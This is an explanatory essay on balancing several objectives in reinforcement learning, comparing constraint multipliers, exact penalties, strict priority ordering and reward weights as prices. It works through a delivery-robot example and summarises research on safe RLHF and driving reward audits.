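The third step raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below it. Suppose the step size is 1000 and the robot switches to the better of Fast and Slow before each update. At λ = 0 it uses Fast, which is 0.02 over the limit, so each update adds 20. After seven updates λ is 140 and the robot switches to Slow. Slow is 0.01 under the limit, so the next update subtracts 10, and at 130 the robot returns to Fast. From then on, λ cycles through 130, 150 and 140, and the robot uses Fast in one round out of three. Over a full cycle it averages 0.02 collisions and 7.33 deliveries, which is the solution.

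With smaller steps, λ settles close to 133.3. This number is useful because it shows how quickly deliveries would increase if the limit were relaxed. Relaxing it from 0.02 to 0.021, for example, would allow 0.133 more deliveries a day. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation." An operator who thinks a collision is far worse than losing 133 deliveries has a reason to choose a stricter limit.

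### Searching for weights in a video game

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find weights by search. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps with each combination.

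| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so all seven weights satisfied that requirement. Avoiding lava interferes much more. Good weights may still lie between the values in the grid, so the 343 failures do not prove that no weights work. But the number of runs grows quickly as requirements are added, and the same grid for five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

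For the constrained version, Roy and colleagues gave each unwanted behaviour a cost of 1 when it occurred and 0 otherwise. The average cost is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the designer can write the limit directly as "in lava at most 1% of the time." With other kinds of cost, a sensible limit can be hard to guess. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what range of costs to expect.

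In experiments by Roy and colleagues, an agent solved the task under each of five limits separately. With all five at once, it stayed within the limits but never learned to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and letting its multiplier also strengthen the main reward. The agent then met all the limits and completed the task. The method also worked in a larger game world with four limits, but needed up to 50 million steps. The multipliers replaced the search over weights, but they needed some careful design.

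### Fixed weights and multipliers in language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to chatbots. They trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. For comparison, they trained it with each of seven fixed weights on harm: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100.

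GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that the adaptive multiplier still did better. They did not try weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. They also report that harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.45% after three rounds of training, but each round also used newly collected data, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

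Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead used limits to keep training from raising a score too far. They trained GPT-2, a still smaller model, to continue conversations, using two automatic scores for how closely its reply matched a human one. Raising either score improved the text at first, then made it worse by other measures. They therefore set each target at the point where the score stopped being useful and used multipliers to adjust the weights to reach it. Two of their constrained methods produced better text than the best fixed weights found in ten runs.

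However, finding the targets had also taken ten runs, and moving them up or down by 10% made the results worse. In this case the limits were no easier to choose than the weights. A collision limit can come from a regulator or an insurer, but nobody knows in advance at what point an automatic text score stops being useful.

### Recent evidence

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the most direct recent case against fixed weights in *Position*. In one of their experiments, a program sorts 400 points into two equally large classes, but the average probability it assigns to class 0 must be at least 70%. Meeting this target necessarily reduces accuracy. They tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. The table shows some of the fixed weights and the typical result with a multiplier.

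| Weight | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| 0.46 | 51.1% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% |
| Multiplier, settling at 1.83 | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow enough in the time available. As with Fast and Slow, most changes to the weight had little effect, and almost all the change in results happened within a narrow range of weights. But the multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights tested, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found a weight that works. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it doesn't rule out that a weighted sum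 could have hit the target.

For some problems, no weight gives the same answer as an explicit limit. Suppose a designer wants to make cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) no higher than 0.5, with x between 0 and 90 degrees. The answer is 30 degrees. If the designer instead minimizes cos(x) plus a weight times sin(x), every weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which is stricter than necessary. At a weight of exactly 1, 0 and 90 degrees tie.

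A constrained run took about 5% longer than a run with a fixed weight in one test and less than 2% longer in another, but constraints save time overall because they require fewer runs. Ramirez and colleagues had to train a network seven times to find a fixed weight that switched off half of its connections, to within a percentage point.

Advocates of constraints make a last argument about accountability. If a manager doubles the collision limit from 0.02 to 0.04, everyone can see that the standard has changed. If an engineer lowers the weight from 150 to 120, the robot switches from Slow to Fast and has four times as many collisions, but the change looks like routine tuning. Advocates recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and weights for preferences without a clear threshold, which would include minutes of delay. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe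 LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines the two in one score for language models, with fixed weights on the soft objectives and multipliers on the hard ones.

Multipliers can also keep adapting after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, leave a trained policy unchanged but make actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, they raise the multiplier if the actual cost was above the budget and lower it if the cost was below. This reduced average cost in all five simulated environments, but it also reduced average return in four. The method doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within its budget, partly because it predicts only the cost of the next step.

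### Exact penalties

A designer can also enforce a limit with a fixed weight by penalising only the amount above it:

score = deliveries − w × max(0, collisions − 0.02)

Fast now scores 10 − 0.02w, Medium scores 7 and Slow scores 6, so Medium has the highest score at every weight above 150. If the robot can alternate between policies, any weight above 133.3, the value of the multiplier at the solution, gives the mixture with 7.33 deliveries. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a large enough finite weight gives the same answer as the constraint. Setting the weight too high doesn't change which policy is best, whereas in the ordinary weighted sum it would make the robot choose Slow.

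The penalty needs a sharp corner at the limit. If the designer squares the excess to make the function smoother, no finite weight makes the excess zero. Each extra collision allows 133.3 more deliveries, so the robot earns the most reward when the excess is 66.7 ÷ w, where w is the penalty weight. That is 0.0067 collisions a day with a weight of 10,000 and 0.00007 with a weight of a million.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use an exact penalty to train a language model. They prove that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R ÷ ε, where R is the largest possible reward. When rewards are never negative, as with deliveries, breaking the limit can gain at most R, so the penalty for the excess can't be larger than R. If the robot can make at most ten deliveries, a weight of 10,000 keeps the excess below 0.001. This bound is cautious, since a weight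 of 150 was enough to remove the excess completely. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight. Human evaluators preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, but the team had also changed how it measured harm, so the penalty may not explain the improvement.

Unlike an ordinary reward for each collision, an exact penalty depends on the robot's average, so the training algorithm has to estimate that average and apply the weight only while the average is above the limit. If a programmer instead applies the formula to each day separately, only days with a collision exceed the 0.02 limit. The robot then loses 0.98w for each of those days, which is the original weighted sum with a slightly smaller weight.

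### Impossible limits

If the operator asks for at most 0.005 collisions a day, none of the three policies meets the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely. Roy and colleagues deliberately created this situation. For the first 7.5 million steps of training, they required that their character never touch the ground. The multiplier grew until learning broke down and performance collapsed. When they rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights summed to 1, training remained stable, and the agent could still learn after they replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one.

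Ramirez and colleagues see a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that a limit may be impossible to meet, whereas a fixed weight provides no such warning. With an exact penalty and a weight above 133.3, the robot would use Slow, which comes closest to the limit of 0.005, and the operator would discover that Slow still exceeds the limit only by checking the collision rate.

A system can meet some limits only by doing almost nothing. A delivery robot can avoid all collisions by staying parked, but then it makes no deliveries. Roy and colleagues' agent behaved similarly when it had to meet five limits at once. It is therefore worth setting a minimum for performance on the main task as well.

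### Averages and rare disasters

A limit on average harm doesn't restrict how the harm is distributed. A robot that hits one person every fifty days averages 0.02 collisions a day, and so does one that drives safely for 999 days and hits twenty people on the next. Dai and colleagues first required every response to be harmless, but switched to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. Harmless responses have negative harm scores in their system, so under a limit of zero on the average, nine responses at −1 can offset one at +9. Pandit and colleagues criticise multipliers for controlling only averages, but their exact penalty also applies to the average harm score and not to each response.

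Researchers have tried stricter kinds of limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each situation, so that a safe motorway can't offset a dangerous crossing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a follow-up to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The robot's operator could add a second limit, on the probability of more than one collision in a day.

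Rare events are also hard to measure. If Fast has a 4% chance of a collision each day, it has about a 13% chance of getting through fifty days without one. If that happens, the algorithm would lower the multiplier even though Fast causes twice as many collisions as the limit allows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this kind of uncertainty by requiring high confidence that the model meets its limit. Even then, Ramirez and colleagues warn, a system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, although fixed weights have the same problem.

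### Oscillating multipliers

In the robot example, the average number of collisions over a full cycle met the limit, but the robot was always using either Fast or Slow. A designer who stops training at a random moment has a one-in-three chance of keeping Fast, which causes twice the permitted number of collisions. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantees apply only to the average of the policies seen during training. Pandit and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of many versions of a large language model is not practical.

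The oscillation occurs because the multiplier responds to past violations. It keeps rising until the policy is back under the limit, and by then it may be much too high. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reduced the oscillation by also using the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, much as a good thermostat turns down the heating before the room reaches its target temperature. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that an immediate response would not help, because the multiplier that maximises the penalty for a fixed policy is zero below the limit and the highest permitted value above it. They propose a smoother response, and their method met its average cost limits in all six settings of a safety benchmark.

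Damping can also let training settle on a policy that no weighted sum would choose. At λ = 133.3, Fast and Slow each score 7.33 in the Lagrangian and Medium scores 7. A damping penalty of 5000 times the squared distance from the limit lowers Fast to 5.33 and Slow to 6.83 but leaves Medium at 7, because Medium is exactly at the limit. Medium now scores highest, and the multiplier stops moving. Ramirez and colleagues needed this kind of damping to solve their cosine problem, where the plain update kept oscillating or stopped at the wrong answer.

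Large multipliers can also make each training step too large. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the steps moderate without changing which policy is best. Moskovitz and colleagues instead passed their multipliers through a function that bounded them between −1 and 1, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this kept the multipliers high for too long after the model had met its targets. Standardising rewards during training can also distort multipliers.

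### Doing better than the limit

Under a limit, there is no reward for going below it. Suppose an engineer finds a new policy with 7.3 deliveries a day and no collisions. With a limit of 0.02 collisions a day, the robot would use the new policy on half of days and Fast on the rest. It would make 8.65 deliveries a day and cause about seven collisions a year, so the safer policy would lead to more deliveries rather than fewer collisions.

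The simplest remedy is to keep a moderate weight on collisions as well as the limit. The new policy makes 2.7 fewer deliveries than Fast and has 0.04 fewer collisions, so any weight above 67.5 makes the robot use it every day. The limit still protects against a weight that is too low. The designer only has to keep the weight below 133.3, because a higher one would make the robot return to Slow when the new policy is unavailable. Strict priority would choose the new policy on safety alone, even if it made only one delivery a day.

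## The case for optimising objectives strictly in order

A designer who wants collisions to be as rare as possible, not just below a limit, can give the algorithm a ranked list of objectives without weights. Nobody then has to decide how many minutes a parcel is worth. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues for ranking because most people agree that a classifier's accuracy matters more than its size, but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over weights of 0.67 and 0.33. It concedes that some sets of objectives have no natural ranking.

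A strict order also suits a designer who doesn't know how safe the system can be. For the delivery robot, a limit of 0.005 collisions a day was impossible to meet, and a limit of 0.02 allowed twice as many collisions as Slow causes. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer strict order to constraints, since a strict-order algorithm finds the best attainable level of safety without needing a limit.

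### One pass per tier

The usual method handles one tier at a time:

1. Find the best value that any option achieves on tier 1.
2. Discard every option that falls short of this value by more than the slack, which is the loss the designer will accept on that tier for the sake of the tiers below.
3. Repeat both steps on tier 2 with the remaining options, and continue down the list.

The table applies this to the robot's four plans. In every case the first pass removes the crowd, which injures someone.

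| Slack | Left after the pass on stop commands | Left after the pass on parcels | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long way, kerb | Long way | Long way, 25 minutes late |
| One parcel | Long way, kerb | Long way, kerb | Kerb, 6 minutes late |
| One stop command | Long way, kerb, driving on | Long way, driving on | Driving on, 2 minutes late |

Without slack, the robot accepts any delay to save a parcel. A slack of one parcel lets it take the kerb, and a slack of one stop command makes it save 23 minutes by ignoring the command.

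Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimisation program, offers this method as a standard feature. Its manual page, *Multiple Objectives*, describes one pass for each priority level. If the lowest possible cost is 100 and the user sets a tolerance of 20, later passes may choose any solution with a cost of up to 120. The default tolerance is a millionth, not zero. Objectives on the same level share a pass and have weights, so the robot's designer could rank injuries and stop commands strictly while trading parcels against minutes.

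### Strict order and weights on the same problems

Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, compared the two approaches on 48 artificial scheduling problems in which a provider must assign carers to patients' visits. The top priority is continuity, which means sending as few different carers as possible to a patient's repeated visits. Overtime comes next, followed by how well each carer suits the service. An earlier weighted score for this task lets a good match between carer and service make up for an extra carer or more overtime.

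Strict order improved both continuity and overtime in 42 of the 48 problems and made neither worse in any. The median schedule had 5.5 fewer extra carers and 12 fewer units of overtime, but its compatibility score was 6.3% lower. In 36 problems, every schedule with the best weighted score was worse on both continuity and overtime, so the improvement did not depend on which tied schedule the solver returned.

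The team then increased the weights. With continuity and overtime weights of 1, 4 and 8, the weighted score matched the strict result in 0, 8 and 25 of the 48 problems. No combination they tried matched it in all 48, but they tried no weight higher than 8. Each problem has at most 200 visits, with compatibility ratings from 0 to 4, so compatibility can vary by at most 800 points and overtime by at most 200 units. Under the dominance condition, weights of 801 points for a unit of overtime and 801 × 200 + 800 + 1 = 161,001 points for an extra carer would therefore have been enough. The experiment shows that moderate weights can fail badly, but it does not show that strict order requires abandoning weights.

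Slack made little difference to overtime here. Allowing one more extra carer than necessary reduced overtime in only three problems, by one unit each on average, and raised the compatibility score by a median of 8 points. Three passes also take longer than one. On a second set of 48 problems, the median time rose from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for Gurobi and from 27 to 94 seconds for a MaxSAT solver. However, the MaxSAT solver finished every problem when it optimised the objectives in strict order, and ran out of time on two when it used weights.

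Weights that satisfy the dominance condition need only one pass. Kieu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact MaxSAT Encodings for Balanced Waiting in B2B Meeting Scheduling*, used such weights and proved that the result follows the strict order. Their first priority was to make waiting times as equal as possible, followed by shortening the longest wait and then reducing total waiting. Compared with only equalising waiting, adding the other two tiers shortened the longest wait in 11 of 84 problems and total waiting in 56, with no loss of equality.

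Another recent MaxSAT paper, *Ordered Objectives in Maximum Satisfiability* (Berg, Schidler and Järvisalo, 2026), uses "ordered" in a different sense. It studies scores whose conditions form a chain; for example, colouring a map with at least three colours implies using at least two. In four of five test sets, a simple search that tests one level after another solved at least as many of these problems as the best specialist solver. The result is about how quickly a solver can minimise one quantity, such as the longest wait, so it has no bearing on how to rank several.

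### Very large weights and computer arithmetic

Gurobi advises users to avoid weights above a million or below a millionth. Very large weights can cause numerical errors, while very small ones can push an objective's contribution below the solver's tolerances, so the solver effectively ignores it. The home-care weight of 161,001 and the robot's weight of 709,700 are both within this range. The robot's weight protects against differences of 0.01 in the expected number of injuries, but protecting against one-in-a-million differences would require a weight of about 7 billion.

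Neural networks often use less precise arithmetic than solvers do. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 512 and 1024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so 1000 + 1 rounds to 1000, and adding a minute of delay to an injury doesn't change the total. The total also depends on the order of addition. If a program starts with the injury and adds sixty minutes one at a time, the total stays at 1000. If it adds up the minutes first, the total is 1060, which rounds to 1056.

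Programmers can avoid most of this by calculating rewards in a more precise format. The common 32-bit format represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million, and the 64-bit format every whole number up to about 9 million billion. The top weight in the ten-tier set described earlier, about 12 million billion, exceeds even that. Sequential optimisation has no such limit, because it stores a separate number for each tier instead of adding the tiers into one total.

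### Why one score is not enough

Even with perfect arithmetic, no single score can reproduce a strict order over continuous quantities. Suppose the top tier is how much water a robot spills, anywhere from 0 to 1 litre, and the lower tier is whether it arrives on time. For each amount spilled, arriving on time must score higher than arriving late, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different amounts can't overlap, because a smaller spill always outranks a larger one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount would need its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so such a score cannot exist.

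The exact weights for linear programs don't contradict this, because they only have to pick out the best option, not rank all of them. The argument matters even when outcomes are whole-number counts, because the probability of an injury is continuous.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a single score is enough for choices under uncertainty. They proved that a person acts as if maximising the average of one number exactly when the person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

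- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

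Strict priority violates continuity, which requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. Let A be arriving on time, B arriving 25 minutes late and C injuring someone. With weights of 1000 per injury and 1 per minute late, a gamble between A and C is as good as B when the probability of injury is 2.5%. Under strict priority, no probability makes them equal, because any chance of injury makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of injury the gamble is the same as A, which is better than B.

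In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner examined what follows if we drop the continuity axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, but each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. To compare two gambles, we average each entry over the possible outcomes and decide by the first average that differs. Strict priority is therefore a consistent way to choose between gambles, although a single number per outcome can't express it.

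### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. Their Safety First axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes.

Each safe outcome then has the utilities (0, u), where u is an ordinary reward, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. If pushing through the crowd carries a 1% risk of injury and otherwise gets the robot there on time, its average utilities are (−0.01, 0). The long way round has (0, −25) and is preferred because its first entry is higher. People who use weights to trade objectives off against each other dispute whether even a tiny risk should settle a choice in this way.

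In this version, an unsafe event ends a sequence of actions and always has the same utility, so injuring five people counts as no worse than injuring one. A designer who cares about the number of injuries needs a different first entry, such as the expected count.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small planning problem. A system has four steps to move between neighbouring positions, some of which give a reward. Leaving a green, red or blue position carries a 10% risk of disaster, so the probability of staying safe is 0.9 on a path that leaves one such position and 0.81 on a path that leaves two. From the green position, the system should go left because it is safer, even though the reward is higher on the right. From the red position, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right, where it can collect more reward. The system needs two numbers to make these decisions: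 the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

### Policies without randomness

Under a limit of 0.02 collisions a day, the robot's best policy was to choose Fast at random on a third of days. With constraints, the best fixed policy can also depend on where the system is likely to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict priority avoids both complications in a finite problem if future rewards are discounted. As with a single reward, some policy that needs no randomness is then always best from every starting position.

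They trace the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained problems violate and strict priority satisfies. Suppose the robot's operator can also leave it parked, with no deliveries and no collisions. With a limit of 0.02 collisions, Slow is acceptable and Fast is not, so the operator prefers Slow. But if a coin toss keeps the robot parked on half the days, using Fast on the other half averages 0.02 collisions and 5 deliveries, while using Slow averages 0.005 collisions and 3 deliveries. The operator now prefers Fast, although the parked days are the same in both cases. An operator who follows strict priority prefers Slow both times.

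A fixed rule is easier to inspect and test than a random mixture, but this doesn't show that strict priority is the right goal. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives people would never trade off may be uncommon. They also note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, which fits the finding that large enough weights always exist in finite problems.

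### Learning algorithms

A solver can compare complete plans, but a system that learns by trial and error has only estimates. Many such systems estimate the expected return from each possible action. In the method of Skalse and colleagues, the system learns separate estimates for each objective and uses them to filter actions one tier at a time. It keeps the actions whose estimated value on tier 1 is within a tolerance τ of the best, then applies the same filter to those actions on tier 2, and so on. It chooses at random among those left.

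They prove that this method reaches the strict-priority policy in a finite problem if τ is positive but smaller than every difference between the true values of two actions. This presumably means every nonzero difference, since the condition would otherwise rule out exact ties, the only cases where a lower tier matters. The designer can't know the smallest difference in advance. If τ is too large, the loss on each of the top two tiers can reach τ ÷ (1 − γ), because the system may give up τ at every step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that loss is 1.

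Skalse and colleagues also describe a version for neural networks that choose actions directly. It trains the network on the top objective, records the level it reaches, and then uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold that level while improving the next objective. The designer therefore doesn't have to set the level.

Skalse and colleagues' tests had mixed results. In one, a system balancing a pole on a cart had to keep the cart inside a safe region, and the filtering method earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, the same method was the safest but earned no reward. At a busy simulated intersection, every method collided about as often as a driver acting at random, but still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A designer who ranked avoiding collisions first might prefer a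 warning, since optimising in strict order doesn't show when the best level of safety found is unacceptable.

### Continuous actions

The filter has to compare every action, which is impossible when a robot can turn its wheels by any angle. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) instead samples many actions and rejects those that are too far from the best on a higher tier. In effect, this adds 0 to the lower tier's value for a permitted action and minus infinity for a forbidden one. The result is a single score, but it requires infinite penalties and a tolerance on each higher tier.

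In Rietz and colleagues' main test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid an arch-shaped obstacle and, as a lower priority, reach a goal. It first learned each task separately. When the researchers combined the two without further training, the vehicle never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the arch. Further training on data they had already collected taught it to drive out and around. They also compared the prioritised method with five alternatives, three of which had also learned to avoid the obstacle first and two of which learned both tasks at once. Only the prioritised method kept collisions at zero while it learned to reach the goal. The unsuccessful alternatives included one that subtracted reward for breaking the priority. The prioritised method also kept a simulated robot arm away from a forbidden area, whereas an arm that added the two tasks together moved through it.

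Designers must still choose the tolerances by hand, in the units of the learned values, which can be hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining a few key situations and picking a tolerance that excludes the actions one wants to forbid.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the tolerance to zero and applies the order to the training updates. The algorithm calculates each objective's gradient, the direction of change in the network that improves that objective fastest. It then looks for the direction closest to the lower tier's gradient that does not make any higher tier worse. If the top tier's gradient is (1, 0) and the lower tier's is (−1, 1), following the lower one would harm the top tier. The algorithm removes the harmful part and moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves the lower tier and leaves the top one unchanged. This protection is exact only for very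 small steps.

Pure projection can get stuck because the top tier never improves while training follows the lower one. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a tier at random before each update and improve it while protecting only the tiers above it. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table shows average scores over ten runs. LPPO is the neural network method of Skalse and colleagues, LPA is an earlier projection method, and an obstacle score of 0 means no collisions.

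| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random tiers | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle. But a strict ranking of these averages puts it last, because it scored 98 on the most important objective and the others scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration and count the task as completed. This is sensible, but it means they applied slack when interpreting the results.

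The same thing happened when they trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order. On the top priority, staying upright, LPPG-RL averaged 543 against 571 for a standard algorithm with fixed weights, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. LPPG-RL did much better on forward movement, with 108 against 62, and used less energy.

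### Ties and the choice of slack

These results illustrate the main practical objection to strict order, which is that learned values are almost never exactly equal. Suppose the robot estimates 0.0100 collisions a day on one route and 0.0101 on another. Without slack it must take the first route, even if the second allows twice as many deliveries, and next week's data may reverse the ranking. The lower tiers then never affect the choice, which depends on random error in the top tier's estimates.

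Slack solves this if it is larger than the error in the estimates and smaller than any difference the designer cares about. If the error is larger than the differences that matter, no slack will work, and the robot needs more data. Skalse and colleagues also mention making the slack a proportion of the best value, or rounding the values to a low-precision format so that nearly equal ones become ties. Rounding can erase a lower tier from a weighted sum, but here it would create ties that the lower tier could break.

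Critics object that someone still has to choose the slack. It is at least in the same units as the objective, like a constraint limit, and the maximum it allows falls when safety improves. Slow causes 0.01 collisions a day, so a slack of 0.01 allows the robot up to 0.02. If an engineer then finds the policy with 7.3 deliveries a day and no collisions, the maximum falls to 0.01. The robot would use the new policy on three quarters of days and Fast on the rest, making about 8 deliveries a day with half as many collisions as before. Under a fixed limit of 0.02, collisions would have stayed the same.

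But this also means that an option the robot never takes can change its choice. Suppose it can go over the kerb, which breaks one parcel and makes it 6 minutes late, or take a cobbled street, which breaks two and gets it there on time. With a slack of one parcel, it may break one more than the route that breaks the fewest, so it can break two and takes the cobbled street. If the long way round then opens, which breaks none, the robot may break only one parcel, so it switches to the kerb.

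The amount of slack also doesn't depend on how much the lower tiers gain from it. With a slack of one parcel, the robot would break a parcel to save 19 minutes, but also to save one second. To make it break a parcel only when the time saved is worthwhile, the designer has to decide how many minutes a parcel is worth, a decision that strict order was meant to avoid.

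## The case for treating weights as prices

Strict order with slack still requires the robot's designer to decide how many minutes a parcel is worth. People who treat weights as prices think designers should openly make the same kind of decision for every pair of objectives, including pairs that involve injuries. Any trip through a town carries some risk of hurting someone, so any robot that makes deliveries accepts some of that risk in exchange for deliveries, at a rate set by the weights.

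With weights of 1000 per injury and 1 per minute late, an extra injury risk of q lowers the robot's expected score by 1000q, while saving a minute raises it by 1. The robot will therefore take the risk to save a minute if q is below 0.001, or 0.1%. In general, if a harm weighs W times as much as one unit of a lower objective, the robot accepts up to a one-in-W chance of the harm to gain that unit. Under strict priority, the robot accepts no added risk, however large the gain.

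| Weight per injury | Largest risk accepted to save 1 minute | Largest risk accepted to save 25 minutes | Injuries in a million trips that each take the largest risk to save 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 in 1000 | 1 in 40 | 1000 |
| 7098 | 1 in 7098 | 1 in 284 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
| Strict priority | None | None | 0 |

The injury weight of 7098 comes from the dominance condition, so a certain injury always outweighs all lower-tier penalties combined. When an injury is uncertain, the weight determines how much risk of injury the robot will accept to avoid those penalties. The robot would accept a 99.98% chance of injuring someone to avoid five ignored stop commands, twelve broken parcels and 90 minutes of delay, which together reach the lower tiers' maximum of 7097 points.

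A designer can set a weight deliberately by dividing the gain by the largest risk they would accept for it. If they would accept at most a one-in-ten-million risk of injury to save a minute, injury needs a weight of ten million, with each minute saved counting as one.

On this view, a reward function can trade safety against other goals without being faulty. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with a penalty for fuel use, which in principle discourages it from accelerating out of the way of a crash. They argue that if the weights are right, the penalty should have a negligible effect on the number of crashes, because avoiding a crash is worth far more than the fuel. The tradeoff becomes a problem when the weights are wrong, so a designer needs some way to check them.

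### Indifference points

Few people can say whether 1000 is the right penalty for a crash, but many can say how dangerous a trip would have to be before they cancelled it. Drivers make this judgement when they stay at home in a snowstorm. Knox and colleagues use it to test reward functions by comparing the returns for a car that arrives safely, one that crashes halfway, and one that stays parked.

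If arriving scores highest and crashing lowest, some probability of success p gives driving the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The indifference point is therefore a crash probability of 1 − p. Such a point must exist for any single score, by the continuity axiom that strict priority violates. To make the result easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance:

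kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is there because a crashed trip covers half the route.

In the worked example, a success scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a crash scores −10. The probability of success at the indifference point is therefore p = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, or three crashes for every success. If the route is 1 km long and each crash happens halfway along it, these four trips cover 2.5 km, which is about 0.83 km per crash. A designer might not notice a problem from the three scores alone, but would see that a car that crashes every 830 metres is unacceptable.

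### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the 19 publications in their review in detail, all from 2017 to 2020. In one of the ten, collisions were impossible. In seven of the other nine, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, so the reward favoured driving even if every trip ended in a crash. The table shows the two rewards that passed this first check and two of the seven that failed it.

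| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Highest crash risk accepted per trip | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2342 | −120 | −31 | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1225 | Any | No minimum |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1003 | Any | No minimum |

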